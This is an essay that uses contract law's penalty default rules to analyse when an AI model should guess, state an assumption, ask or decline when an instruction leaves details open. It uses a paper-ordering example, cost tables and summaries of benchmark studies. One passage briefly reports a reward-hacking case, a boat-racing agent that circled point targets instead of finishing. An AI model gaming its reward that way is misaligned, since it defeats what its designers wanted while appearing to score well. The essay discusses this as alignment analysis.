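# Penalty default rules as a model for when an AI should ask instead of guess

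## What penalty default rules are and how they bear on unclear instructions to an AI

A penalty default rule is a legal rule that fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party does not want. That party can avoid the term by writing a different one into the contract, which reveals something it had withheld or had not bothered to write down. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named the idea in 1989 in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, a *Yale Law Journal* article. Lawyers also call such rules information-forcing, because they give a party a reason to disclose what it knows before anyone has to fill the gap.

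Principals, the people or organisations whose instructions an AI carries out, also leave details open. An office manager who tells an AI assistant to "order paper for the office" has not said how many boxes. The assistant can guess the number or ask. A less obvious policy, modelled on penalty defaults, is that the assistant could decline to guess and make this known, so that the manager includes the number in the request from the start.

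### Why contracts have gaps

A gap is a point that a contract or instruction leaves open and that somebody must settle before acting. Even agreements that look finished can have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise specifies a quantity, a date and a price, but not what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

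A contract with no gaps would set out each party's rights and duties in every possible state of affairs. Economists use this imaginary contract as a yardstick, but no real contract does this, as Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law*. People cannot foresee everything, and a term covering an unlikely event may not be worth the time it takes to draft. Some terms would be useless because no court could verify the facts they depend on. Parties also leave terms open on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or trust a court to decide later with better information. Sometimes one side stays quiet for advantage, because raising the point would reveal something it would rather hide.

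Katz (2005), in *Contractual Incompleteness*, adds that parties often leave a term unresolved without realising it, partly from limited attention and partly because ordinary language is ambiguous. They routinely discover the gap only once they disagree. An unpleasant default can therefore prompt someone who skipped a term to save effort to speak up, but not someone who never noticed the term was missing, unless the rule is prominent enough to make them look.

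### Default rules and their kinds

A default rule fills a gap unless the parties say otherwise, while a mandatory rule binds them whatever they say. For example, under the Uniform Commercial Code (U.C.C.), a model statute whose article on sales nearly every American state has enacted, the parties can vary most provisions by agreement but cannot disclaim the duty of good faith. An AI that refuses to help build a weapon, however the request is worded, is following something like a mandatory rule. That refusal is not a penalty default, because the principal cannot lift it by giving more detail.

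The most familiar kind of default is the majoritarian default, which lawmakers set at what most parties would have chosen. Craswell gives two economic arguments for it, both about the cost of writing terms. If specifying a term would cost more than it is worth, the parties will accept whatever rule the law supplies, so that rule should be a good one. If specifying a term is merely a nuisance, a well-chosen default saves most parties the trouble. But Ayres and Gertner observed that the best single rule also depends on what it costs each kind of party to contract around it, so a rule that suits fewer people can be better if the others can contract around it cheaply.

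A tailored default is the rule that the particular parties would have chosen. To set one, a court has to apply a vague standard, such as what is "reasonable" in the circumstances. This leads to longer litigation and more mistakes, and makes it harder for the parties to predict which rule will govern them. Without these drawbacks, tailored defaults would be strictly better than untailored ones.

Unlike majoritarian and tailored defaults, which succeed when people leave them in place, a penalty default succeeds when people replace it with a term of their own. *Democratic Defaults*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, still describes the economic approach as a choice between filling the gap with the term that maximises the parties' joint welfare and giving them an incentive to write the term themselves.

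### A missing price and a missing quantity

The law of sales uses both approaches within a few sections of the same statute. Suppose a stationer and an office sign a note for 200 boxes of copier paper, to arrive on 1 March, but leave out the price. Under *§2-305. Open price term*, Maine's enactment of the U.C.C. rule, they can still have a binding sale if they meant to make one, and the price is a reasonable price at the time for delivery.

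Suppose instead that the note gives a price of $40 a box but no number of boxes. The Maine Legislature's *§2-201. Formal requirements* governs sales of goods for $500 or more. A signed record of the deal can omit a term and still be good enough, but a court will not enforce the contract "beyond the quantity of goods shown in the record". This record shows no quantity, so a court has nothing to enforce, and it will not pick a reasonable number of boxes itself. The statute has exceptions, and a quantity need not be a numeral, since the U.C.C. also recognises a promise to buy all the paper the office requires that year.

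People sign purchase agreements to buy something, so a default quantity of zero can't be what most parties would have chosen. According to Ayres and Gertner, the law treats a missing price and a missing quantity differently because a reasonable quantity is harder for a court to determine. To find a reasonable price, a court can look at what copier paper was selling for. To find a reasonable quantity, it would have to work out how much paper this office used and what supplying it would have cost this stationer. The parties could have settled the quantity beforehand by writing "200", and a default of zero gives them good reason to do so.

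Some scholars dispute that reading. In a reply abstracted in the FSU Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, from a 2006 symposium, Ayres responds to Eric Posner, who claimed that contract law contains no penalty defaults, and to Eric Maskin, who examined whether theory gives any rationale for them. There is room for doubt about the quantity rule because it belongs to the statute of frauds, the old requirement of a signed record, which guards against invented agreements. Craswell also allows that lawmakers sometimes choose a default because it is easy to administer. So the drafters may have set the default quantity at zero more out of concern about proof than to make buyers and sellers state a quantity. For someone borrowing the rule as a design, the drafters' motive matters less than whether people who know the rule write the quantity down.

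### Four responses to a gap

An AI can respond to a gap in an instruction in four broad ways, each with a rough counterpart in law. The office's one-line request for paper can again serve as an example.

- The assistant can guess silently. It orders twenty boxes and mentions nothing. This is the court supplying a reasonable price. If the assistant uses what offices of that size usually buy, it is applying a majoritarian default; if it uses this office's own past orders, a tailored one.
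- It can proceed on a stated assumption, a guess that it discloses while going ahead: it orders twenty boxes and reports that it took the number from last month's order. The U.C.C. has a similar device for merchants. One merchant sends the other a written confirmation of their deal, and a recipient who has reason to know what it contains and does not object within ten days can no longer escape on the ground that it never signed anything. The likeness holds only while there is time to object. An order that ships within the hour leaves little.
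- It can ask and wait, putting a clarifying question to the manager and ordering nothing until the answer comes. The counterpart is negotiation before signing, or the form on which an insurer puts questions to an applicant before cover begins.
- It can decline until the manager specifies the number. This is the missing quantity: no number, no order.

Craswell's account of contract law suggests that declining to act still imposes something on the principal, though it can look neutral. He argues that a court that refused to enforce any incomplete contract would still be applying a default rule, because the refusal itself determines what the parties owe each other. Likewise, the assistant that orders no paper has chosen zero boxes for the time being, and the office may run out.

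Another difference between an AI and a court weakens the case for declining. A court fills gaps after the deal has gone wrong, when both parties stand to gain or lose money depending on what they claim to have intended. An AI usually finds the gap before acting, when its principal may be able to reply within seconds and have good reason to answer truthfully. Asking for the missing number then takes little more effort than including it would have. An agent working overnight, after the author of its instruction has gone home, is in a position closer to the court's.

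### How a question differs from a penalty default

Asking and declining can produce the same conversation, in which the assistant holds off, the manager supplies a number, and the paper arrives. But they affect the next request differently. A manager who is asked "How many boxes?" and answers "twenty" may well leave the number out again a month later, because leaving it out had no bad consequence. Being asked could even encourage the habit, since a manager who expects the question can rely on the assistant to remember which details matter.

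A penalty default changes how people write instructions. Suppose an office announces that its AI assistant won't place an order without a quantity. A manager about to enter a long meeting knows that a request without a number won be filled, and so types "twenty boxes". The assistant doesn't have to ask or decline. Because a rule that works well rarely leads to a refusal, the number of refusals is a poor measure of whether the rule is any good. A better measure is whether instructions are more complete than they were before the rule.

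An AI's response to an unclear instruction is therefore a penalty default only if the principal can foresee it and would rather avoid it. A refusal without warning doesn't qualify, because it comes too late to change the instruction and only inconveniences the principal. It may teach them something for next time, but a person who uses the system once has no next time. A clarifying question can be a penalty default too. If an assistant always stops to ask about quantity, and its users know this and dislike the wait, then the wait is a mild penalty that gives them a reason to specify the quantity in advance.

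A penalty default can fail even when the parties can foresee the penalty. Craswell lists two drawbacks of these rules: contracting around them takes effort, and parties who forget to do so are stuck with a result that was not designed to suit them. An assistant faces the same problem when a manager who knows the policy is in a hurry and leaves out the number when it matters.

### Incomplete contracts in AI alignment

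Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, have already applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people concerned want. They focused on the reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise in training. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of such failures to the causes of gaps in contracts. Designers, like contract drafters, can't think of every contingency and don't find it worthwhile to code for all of them. Designers also have to leave out what no known learning method can handle, much as drafters have to leave out what no court could verify. They conclude that misspecified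 rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Their main proposal, though, points towards better gap-filling rather than penalties. In a known example they use, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover with an equally bare contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom imply a term against breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can consult such outside norms for themselves. This seems right for the vase, since a robot that refused to lift a box until somebody had specified a policy on vases would be unbearable. But they also consider cases where the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or where the vase is sacred to those patients. In those cases the general norm no longer settles what the robot should do, and somebody has to say what they want.

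They cite Ayres and Gertner not for the penalty default but for one reason contracts have gaps: a party with private information may avoid raising a contingency because doing so would reveal what it knows. They doubt that this kind of strategic explanation carries over straightforwardly to AI, since designers and machines do not bargain over rewards as people bargain over contracts. The doubt seems right for most instructions too. The office manager, for example, is not hiding the number of boxes. The quantity rule, which is justified by cost, is therefore a better model for an AI than any penalty default aimed at a party withholding information. Extending it to instructions is still an analogy. The law offers a design worth trying, but it does not prove that people will treat an assistant's policy as buyers and sellers treat a statute.

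The more often a guess would suffice, the less room there is for such a design. In the study *Generative Gap Filling*, researchers hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, and large language models did so nearly nine times in ten. The researchers take this as a sign that true gaps are rarer than lawyers suppose. But the models had the rest of the contract to work from, and the parties had actually agreed on the hidden term. A single line about paper gives an AI much less to go on. Even so, the instruction is underspecified only if the context, such as past orders and the size of the storeroom, also fails to settle which action the manager wants.

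## Finding what an instruction leaves open and how well it can be guessed

Before an AI can choose whether to guess, state an assumption, ask or decline, it needs to list the points that the instruction leaves open and estimate how often a guess about each would be right. An assistant ordering paper does not need to ask for the delivery address if the office has only one, but the number of boxes may be much harder to infer.

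### Listing the gaps

Listing what an instruction leaves open is hard because nothing in the text marks a missing detail. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts missing details with ambiguity, which a careful reader can spot because the request contains the competing readings. A request that lacks a detail can look clear, and a model can answer it confidently by assuming a value without asking. Users are little help because they rarely know what information the model lacks.

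A checklist of what instructions tend to leave out makes the gaps easier to find. The checklist in *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks, covers the goal, the constraints, the inputs and the context. It came from studying how AI agents (systems that act through software tools) failed at 33 tasks. The method also scores each removable piece of an instruction for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A checklist should include both scores, because a gap deserves attention only if a wrong guess is reasonably likely and would do some harm.

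Some gaps are easy to miss even after the work is finished, because an agent can complete a task without knowing about a constraint such as a spending limit. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete tasks, an unclear or missing goal cut the share of tasks completed by 57 percentage points. When constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but every completed run failed the checks on those constraints.

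The list of what an instruction leaves open should also include the target of the action, even when it seems obvious. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which covers 69 families of tasks in deploying and running software, an unclear target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

### Tracing an action back to its source

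Another way to find gaps is to trace where each part of the agent's proposed action came from. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) borrows this idea from databases and auditing, where provenance means the origin and history of a piece of data. Its method checks a proposed action in three stages.

First, the tool must suit the request. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent uses the tool that sends money, the action fails this check. Second, every value the agent enters must come from the user's words or the results of earlier steps. The value need not appear there word for word, so a payment of $1,700 is fine if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Text the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email, is exempt. Third, the action must be the only one that passes the first two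 checks. If the user says only "handle it" about a payment request, paying and declining both pass, so the context doesn't show which one the user wants.

Suppose the office assistant receives the instruction "order paper for the office" and looks up the last three orders. All three were for letter-size copier paper, delivered to the same address, in quantities of 12, 20 and 35 boxes. The assistant proposes to order 20 boxes.

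| Part of the order | Proposed value | Source | Another value equally well supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Letter-size copier paper | All three past orders | No |
| Address | The office | All three past orders | No |
| Quantity | 20 boxes | One past order | Yes: 12 or 35 |

The quantity has a source, so it would pass a check for made-up numbers. It still fails because 12 and 35 have equally good sources. The assistant has now identified the quantity as the gap, along with two points it needn't ask about.

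She and colleagues built these checks into a program, ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to run them before an agent changes anything. They tested it with 11 models on 148 recorded runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, mostly after an underspecified request. When they simply asked a model to judge each action, it missed 44.3% of these runs on average, compared with 2.1% for ProvenanceGuard. On a second benchmark of 62 runs with a broader mix of errors, the improvement was smaller, from 32.4% to 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the successful runs on that benchmark, 13.0% against 31.2% for the simple judge. In the first set, it interrupted slightly more of the runs that the researchers had labelled faultless than the simple judge did. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 34 such runs, it could still be real.

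The method checks each action against the agent's own plan, so it can miss a misconceived plan. It also treats uniqueness as all or nothing. If the office had ordered 20 boxes thirty times and 12 boxes once, a strict reading would still flag the quantity, although 20 would be a good guess. Tracing sources can reveal a gap, but someone still has to measure how often a guess would fill it correctly.

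### How often readers recover a hidden contract term

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made that measurement for contracts in *Generative Gap Filling*, the hidden-term study. Their first three agreements came from American court filings that language models were unlikely to have seen in training. For each clause they masked, they wrote a dispute the clause would have resolved. Readers picked one of four outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

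The first contract was between a talent agency and a rapper, who cancelled a show after a fall. The masked clause let the agency keep its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. The second was between a law firm and an injured worker, who accepted a $60,000 settlement without telling the firm. The masked clause entitled the firm to its full fee. The third was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company, which forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles and later refused to take them. The masked clause made the tea company liable for stock produced based on a forecast.

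The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models. The public chose correctly 55% of the time, the law students slightly more often, the lawyers and judges 59% of the time, and the models 88%.

Accuracy varied a lot between contracts. Only 32% of the public got the rapper's contract right, against 71% for the law firm's. The leading models scored above 90% on the rapper's contract, but on the bottle contract the models did no better than the public, and the lawyers did worse than the public. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong assumed that the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a sensible guess and probably the industry norm, but not what these parties had agreed.

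Readers who chose correctly then faced a harder question about the details of the same clause. About 26% of the human readers got both questions right, and 54% of the models did. In 84 runs on the bottle case, a model correctly predicted that the tea company must pay but never picked the right price. Nearly all chose the conspicuous price listed in the contract's first section, but the masked clause did not use that price. A model can therefore correctly predict that money is due but get the amount wrong, which is a problem for an assistant that has to enter a number in an order form.

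Arbel and Hoffman also tested how much the models' success depended on reading the contract. When they supplied only the contract's title and the question, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. They estimate that about two-thirds of the success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. Withholding the contract did not reduce accuracy for the law firm and the bottles, but for the rapper's contract accuracy fell to barely above chance.

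In another version, Arbel and Hoffman used a model to help rewrite each contract so that it favoured the opposite side. Accuracy fell to 60%. The models responded to the changed text, but Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate" in sticking to their predictions.

Three contracts are weak evidence for a general claim, so the researchers repeated the exercise on 119 commercial agreements, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The six models recovered the masked clause 87% of the time. They did best on standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on terms that parties tend to negotiate individually, such as indemnification (61%), the promise to cover another party's losses.

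### Typical and atypical principals

In a footnote, Arbel and Hoffman report the result that matters most for penalty defaults. They had a model sort the 119 masked clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or market term. The models recovered 93.6% of the clauses that did and 59.8% of those that did not. The sorting was exploratory, and experts might disagree with parts of it, but the 59.8% figure is almost the same as the result for the rewritten contracts, which came from a separate test.

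A typical principal wants what most people giving the same instruction want, while an atypical one wants something else. Suppose 100 people give an AI the same instruction and 80 are typical. At the rates in the study, guessing would serve about 75 of the typical principals and 12 of the 20 atypical ones. The other eight atypical principals would get something they did not want, even though the overall rate of 87% seems to favor guessing. If the AI guessed silently, those eight might not find out until later.

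Information-forcing rules are meant for principals with unusual wishes. A typical principal loses little by staying silent, because the AI would have guessed right anyway. An atypical principal knows something that the AI has trouble inferring, so a rule that gets them to speak is more useful. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence against such a rule. Its value depends on how accurately the AI guesses unusual wishes, how many people have them, and how much harm a wrong guess does.

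It would help an AI to know when its principal is atypical, but consulting several models doesn't reliably reveal this. All six models got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, and in each of those the parties had reversed a conventional term. One contract, for example, let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. On two of the five, all six models gave the same wrong answer, so anyone using agreement as a measure of confidence would have been most confident in those answers.

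Reading more of the document helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In a further test on 145 agreements, models had to say which side should win a dispute. Arbel and Hoffman selected the disputes that models tended to get wrong from the description alone. On those, adding the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is roughly chance. The selection makes the starting figure artificially low, but even with the contract, the models were not accurate enough to rely on.

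Arbel and Hoffman are more optimistic about the 60% figure, noting that it is higher than the score of every group of people they tested. That comparison is weak, because the people never read the 119 contracts and answered questions about different clauses. The models also had only four answers to choose from. Elsewhere, Arbel and Hoffman accept the limit, saying that in one-off deals between unusual parties, they would want a court to rely on a model only if the parties had agreed to that in advance. Their examples include a Swiss buyer and a New York seller who disagreed about whether "chicken" included old stewing birds.

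### Requirements that nobody stated

The readers of the masked contracts had a large advantage over an AI assistant, which usually has to discover for itself that something is missing. They knew where the gap was because they were asked about the specific point in dispute, and two of the masked clauses kept their headings, "Settlement" and "Inventory".

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that harder task in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that just follows the instruction will charge customers twice. The user wants each order charged once but hasn't thought to say so, because they don't know what the logs contain.

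Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that a program can check, and an agent can discover all five from the project's code, its records or experiments. The partial instruction covers at most two of them. After a failed attempt, a simulated user describes what went wrong in practice and the agent tries again, with a limit of four attempts in total. For comparison, the researchers gave agents the complete list of requirements in one condition and told them to treat the partial instruction as complete in another.

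Eight leading models' success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they were given the partial instruction instead of the complete list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements in 64% of tasks with the complete list and in 11% without it. Because success requires meeting all five, the drop is smaller when measured by the share of individual requirements met, at roughly 23 to 43 points. When told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted, the models met 16 to 34 points more of the requirements on the first attempt than when they followed it literally. But even after four attempts, none of them matched its own result with the complete list.

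The agents could have found the information they needed. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed the problem. The models also did worse on the research tasks, where breaking a requirement produced no visible error and they had to find the rule by reading.

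These results suggest that pressing principals to be more specific won't always help. A penalty for incomplete instructions would do little for the user with the failing checkout, who can't state a requirement they don't know about, so the agent has to read the logs. But if a manager wants 35 boxes this month because of a conference, no record shows it, and the manager could easily tell the agent. So the list of gaps should also record where the agent is likely to find each answer.

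Both situations seem to be common. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and judged 56% of the opening instructions incomplete. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project or from the session up to that point, and the rest had to come from the user. Some of the evidence an agent could have used, such as error messages, appeared only after work had begun, so an agent could probably have inferred fewer of them at the outset.

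### From a long contract to a two-line instruction

The 88% figure should not be applied to short instructions. A reader can reconstruct a missing contract clause from the others because the clauses constrain one another. The price reflects who bears which risks, and the risks reflect the terms on ending the deal. In the contract study, the condition most like a one-line instruction is the one where models did not see the contract. They scored 68% with four answers to choose from, and close to chance on the least conventional deal. With so little text, a model guesses whatever is usual, which works for typical principals but poorly for others.

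In *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026), an agent stacks blocks from instructions that often omit the number. A simple rule, which copies the height of a neighbouring stack or else assumes three blocks, gets the number right about 65% of the time. A more capable guesser might do better. Always assuming three, the most common number, is right in only 53% of such cases, even though this toy world has few possible answers.

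*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tests how models interpret different speakers. When one speaker left out details that the context made obvious, three models filled the gaps as intended in 89% to 98% of cases. The models still tended to fill gaps from context with a more literal speaker, though less consistently, and this often led to mistakes. They rated themselves less certain about this speaker's incomplete instructions. So a model may get some warning that it is dealing with an atypical principal, at least after several exchanges, even if it doesn't change its guesses enough.

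Past orders, calendars and project files might also help an assistant fill in what a short instruction leaves out, much as the other clauses of a contract help a reader fill a gap in it. Whether they help will vary from one office to the next, and the results from TiGanEval suggest that a model with access to such records won't necessarily use them well.

An organisation could find out by applying the masking method to its own records. It would collect past requests in which managers stated a quantity, delete the number, and see how often the assistant recovers it, counting unusual orders separately. But managers may be more likely to write the number down when it is unusual. If so, the test would make guessing look worse than it is. Arbel and Hoffman face the same problem with contracts, where parties tend to write down what is not obvious. They point out that the bias could also make guessing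 look better than it is, because the gaps that cause real disputes may involve events nobody foresaw.

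## Comparing the costs of guessing, asking and declining

Whether the assistant should guess depends on how often its guesses are right and on the consequences of a wrong one. One wrong order in ten is tolerable if the stationer takes paper back for free, but much less so if the office has to keep it. The choice also depends on how much trouble it would be to find out what the manager wants, and on who has to take that trouble.

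### What each response costs

When an AI guesses wrong, somebody has to undo the result, and the mistake may do harm before anyone notices it. A wrong guess about copier paper may mean a second delivery, while the one about the failing online checkout led to customers paying twice. The harm tends to be greater when the AI doesn't say it guessed, because nobody is looking for a mistake.

A question interrupts the principal and delays the work, and the delay can be much longer than the interruption. A question that arrives at six in the evening may take five seconds to answer but hold up an order until morning.

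Specifying in advance also takes effort. The manager can easily type "20", but may have to check the storeroom first, and has to know that the assistant needs a number at all. Even a clear specification can fail. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) describes repeatedly stressing at a Thai restaurant that he wanted very, very spicy food, and getting a dish that the server later rated "only a three".

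After a refusal, the principal has to specify what was missing and make the request again, and the work waits in the meantime. The manager can do this more easily if the refusal is worded "Add the number of boxes" rather than "Request incomplete". Ayres similarly thinks that judges who rule against a party should normally supply contract language that would have produced the result that party wanted, so that others can use it next time.

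Ayres argues that the rules for escaping a default should minimise the combined cost of errors and transactions. He compares this to the idea that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. His everyday example is the Windows confirmation box for deleting a file, which requires an extra click from everyone so that fewer people lose files by accident. Similarly, an AI's clarifying question adds a step for everyone who is asked so that fewer people get a result they didn't want.

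For a single request that has already arrived, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of the question. If a mistake would be 25 times as bad as a question, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's study of 119 contracts guessed wrong 13% of the time. At that rate, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would be more than about eight times as bad as a question.

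This calculation treats the instruction as fixed, but people might write better instructions if they knew what the assistant would do.

### Ayres and Gertner's model

Ayres and Gertner's analysis of defaults centres on that possibility. In their model, the best default depends on the cost of contracting around it and the cost of failing to. A party that dislikes the default will generally replace it or put up with it, whichever costs less. Lawmakers therefore have to work out who would opt out under each possible rule, who would stay, and what all of this would cost. This is an equilibrium analysis, meaning that it judges a rule by how people behave once they have adjusted to it.

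In a simplified model, *n* parties dislike a default, and each can either opt out at a cost of *c* or keep the default and lose *L*. The default's total cost is *n* × *c* if *c* is less than *L*, and *n* × *L* otherwise. The better of two defaults is the one with the lower total.

For example, a stationer has 100 customers. Sixty are large firms that would give up the right to return unopened paper for a small discount, and forty are small offices that want to keep it. A large firm has a purchasing department that can change the standard form at a cost of 1. A small office has nobody who reads forms, so changing the form would cost it 5, and going without the right would cost it 8.

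A no-returns default costs 200 in total because the small offices pay to opt out, while a default that allows returns costs only 60 because the large firms opt out instead. Allowing returns is much cheaper, even though only a minority prefers it, because the majority can opt out at little cost. If changing the form cost each small office 12, the small offices would accept the no-returns default, which would then cost 320 in total.

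When the parties who dislike a default opt out, the result is called separating, because what each party writes shows which kind it is. A customer who leaves the form alone is then probably content with it. When those parties stay silent because opting out isn't worth it to them, the result is called pooling. The rule then treats both kinds of party alike, and we can infer very little from a customer's silence.

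Adler (1999) challenged this approach in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, which criticizes the prototype for penalty defaults, an English decision that limits damages to losses the breaching party could foresee when the contract was made. Ayres and Gertner replied in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review* with the comment *Majoritarian vs. Minoritarian Defaults*. A minoritarian default suits only a minority of the parties.

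Drawing out information is only one reason to choose such a default. Another is that some people find it harder to opt out than others, as the stationer's customers show. People can also differ in how much they lose if they are stuck with the default. An assistant that orders lunch for a meeting without a list of allergies should probably leave out nuts, although most of the guests would happily eat them. FindLaw's reference text on contract law gives ease of administration as another reason, and this is a possible reason for the zero-quantity rule. Ayres adds that lawmakers may want a default that is hard to leave because it protects people outside the contract.

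### A hundred orders for paper

The same reasoning can compare an AI's possible responses. Suppose 100 managers each send an assistant a one-line order for paper. Ninety are typical and want 20 boxes. The other ten are atypical and want some other number. The costs, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

- A wrong guess costs 50.
- Answering a question costs 2.
- Specifying the number in advance costs 1.
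- A refusal costs 3 more, so a manager who gets one and then supplies the number pays 4.

Let *k* be the share of managers who know the assistant's rule and act on it, and assume it is the same for typical and atypical managers.

| Policy | What the managers pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 20 boxes silently | 10 wrong orders at 50 | 500 |
| Always ask | 100 questions at 2 | 200 |
| Announce in advance that silence means 20 boxes | 10*k* specify at 1; 10(1 − *k*) get a wrong order at 50 | 500 − 490*k* |
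| Announce that there will be no order without a number | 100*k* specify at 1; 100(1 − *k*) get a refusal and pay 4 | 400 − 300*k* |

Asking is cheapest until the share of managers who know the rule, *k*, reaches about 0.61. Above that point, the announced guess is cheapest. Declining is never the best policy at these prices. It becomes cheaper than asking only when *k* reaches two-thirds, where the announced guess costs about 173 and declining costs 200.

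If a question costs 5, asking costs 500 in total, the same as guessing silently. Declining then costs least when *k* is below about 0.53, and the announced guess costs least when *k* is above that value.

Declining does well when few people know the rule because it prevents expensive mistakes. A manager who hasn't heard of the rule loses 4 and still gets the right amount of paper. Declining does worse when the rule is well known, because it makes all 100 managers write down a number, including the 90 who wanted the usual one. If everyone knew the rule, declining would cost 100, compared with 10 for the announced guess.

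The silent guess and the announced guess both lead to an order of 20 boxes when a manager says nothing. The announcement reduces the cost only because the ten atypical managers find out in time what will be ordered if they stay silent. That gives them a reason to speak, so for them the guess is a penalty default. For the other ninety, it is an ordinary majoritarian default that saves them typing. An assistant can therefore push people to give information without refusing anything, provided they know beforehand what it will do if they say nothing.

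The announcement also makes the guess more accurate for those who stay silent. If nobody knows the rule, all 100 managers stay silent, and ten of them are atypical. If 90% know it, nine of those ten speak up, so only one of the 91 who stay silent is atypical.

A stated assumption doesn't have quite the same effect, since the manager learns of it only after sending the instruction. But a manager who orders paper every month can learn from a note saying "I assumed 20 boxes" what to expect if the next order leaves out the quantity.

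### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The announced guess works well only if *k* is high, and putting the rule on a help page won't guarantee that. Ayres counts the effort of learning a rule among the costs of contracting around it, and someone who orders paper once a year may sensibly not bother. Only atypical managers need to act on an announced guess, so if just 30% of them know about it, the policy costs 353 however well everyone else understands it. Atypical managers may also be the least likely to know. For example, a new employee setting up an unusual office could easily be unaware of the rule. It would help to put the rule where people type, such as "20 boxes unless you say otherwise" in the order box.

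Asking costs 200 only if managers never learn from being asked. If those who expect the question include the number in advance, asking costs 200 − 100*k*, and the announced guess costs less than asking only once *k* reaches about 0.77. When a question costs 5, this adjustment doesn't change which policy costs least.

Asking and declining are then almost the same policy. Both get a number from everyone, and managers who know the rule bear a cost of 1 either way. The policies differ only in whether an unprepared manager has to deal with a question or a refusal, so declining can be better only if a refusal is less trouble. It may be when it comes immediately, as when an order form rejects a blank box while the manager is still looking at it. A question from an agent halfway through a long job interrupts whatever else the manager is doing and delays the work that depends on the answer.

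The assistant could also ask selectively. If it could pick out 20 requests that included eight of the ten atypical ones, it would ask 20 questions and make two mistakes, for a total of 140, which is lower than the total for asking everyone. But it would need a reliable way to tell which requests are atypical, and in the contract study even unanimous agreement among six models did not provide one.

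The example also assumes that the assistant always guesses right for typical managers and wrong for atypical ones. At the rates in the contract study, about 94% for conventional clauses and 60% for unconventional ones, it would make just under ten mistakes in 100 orders, almost the same total as before, but nearly six of them would affect typical managers. Those managers couldn't spot the mistake if the assistant announced only that it would order "the usual amount", so it should state the number.

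### How much asking achieved on software jobs

The example also favors asking by assuming that every question finds the gap and that the assistant understands every answer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI agents gain by asking when the work is harder. Its 100 tasks were built from real software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000 in total.

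A coding agent starts with a client's incomplete request and a folder of files. It can then question a simulated client, played by another language model that has the complete requirements. The agent can ask any number of questions, and then it builds the software without further help. The task counts as a success only if the software passes every hidden test.

Li and colleagues ran two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, under three conditions that roughly correspond to guessing, asking and full specification.

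| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking raised Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33 to 53) and Flash's by 34 points (25 to 43). Receiving the complete requirements added another 26 points for Luna (14 to 37) and 32 for Flash (20 to 43). Asking closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and having the complete requirements for Luna, and about 52% for Flash. Even with the complete requirements, both models failed about a quarter of tasks or more, so part of the difficulty was in writing the software.

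The 5% and 6% probably make guessing look worse than it is, because one missed requirement fails the whole task. Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements without any contact, 82.7% after asking and 93.2% with the complete list. By that measure, asking closed about four-fifths of the gap. Some hidden requirements also concern how other programs call the software and the format of its output. An agent that guesses a different format fails the test, although a real client might correct the mistake quickly.

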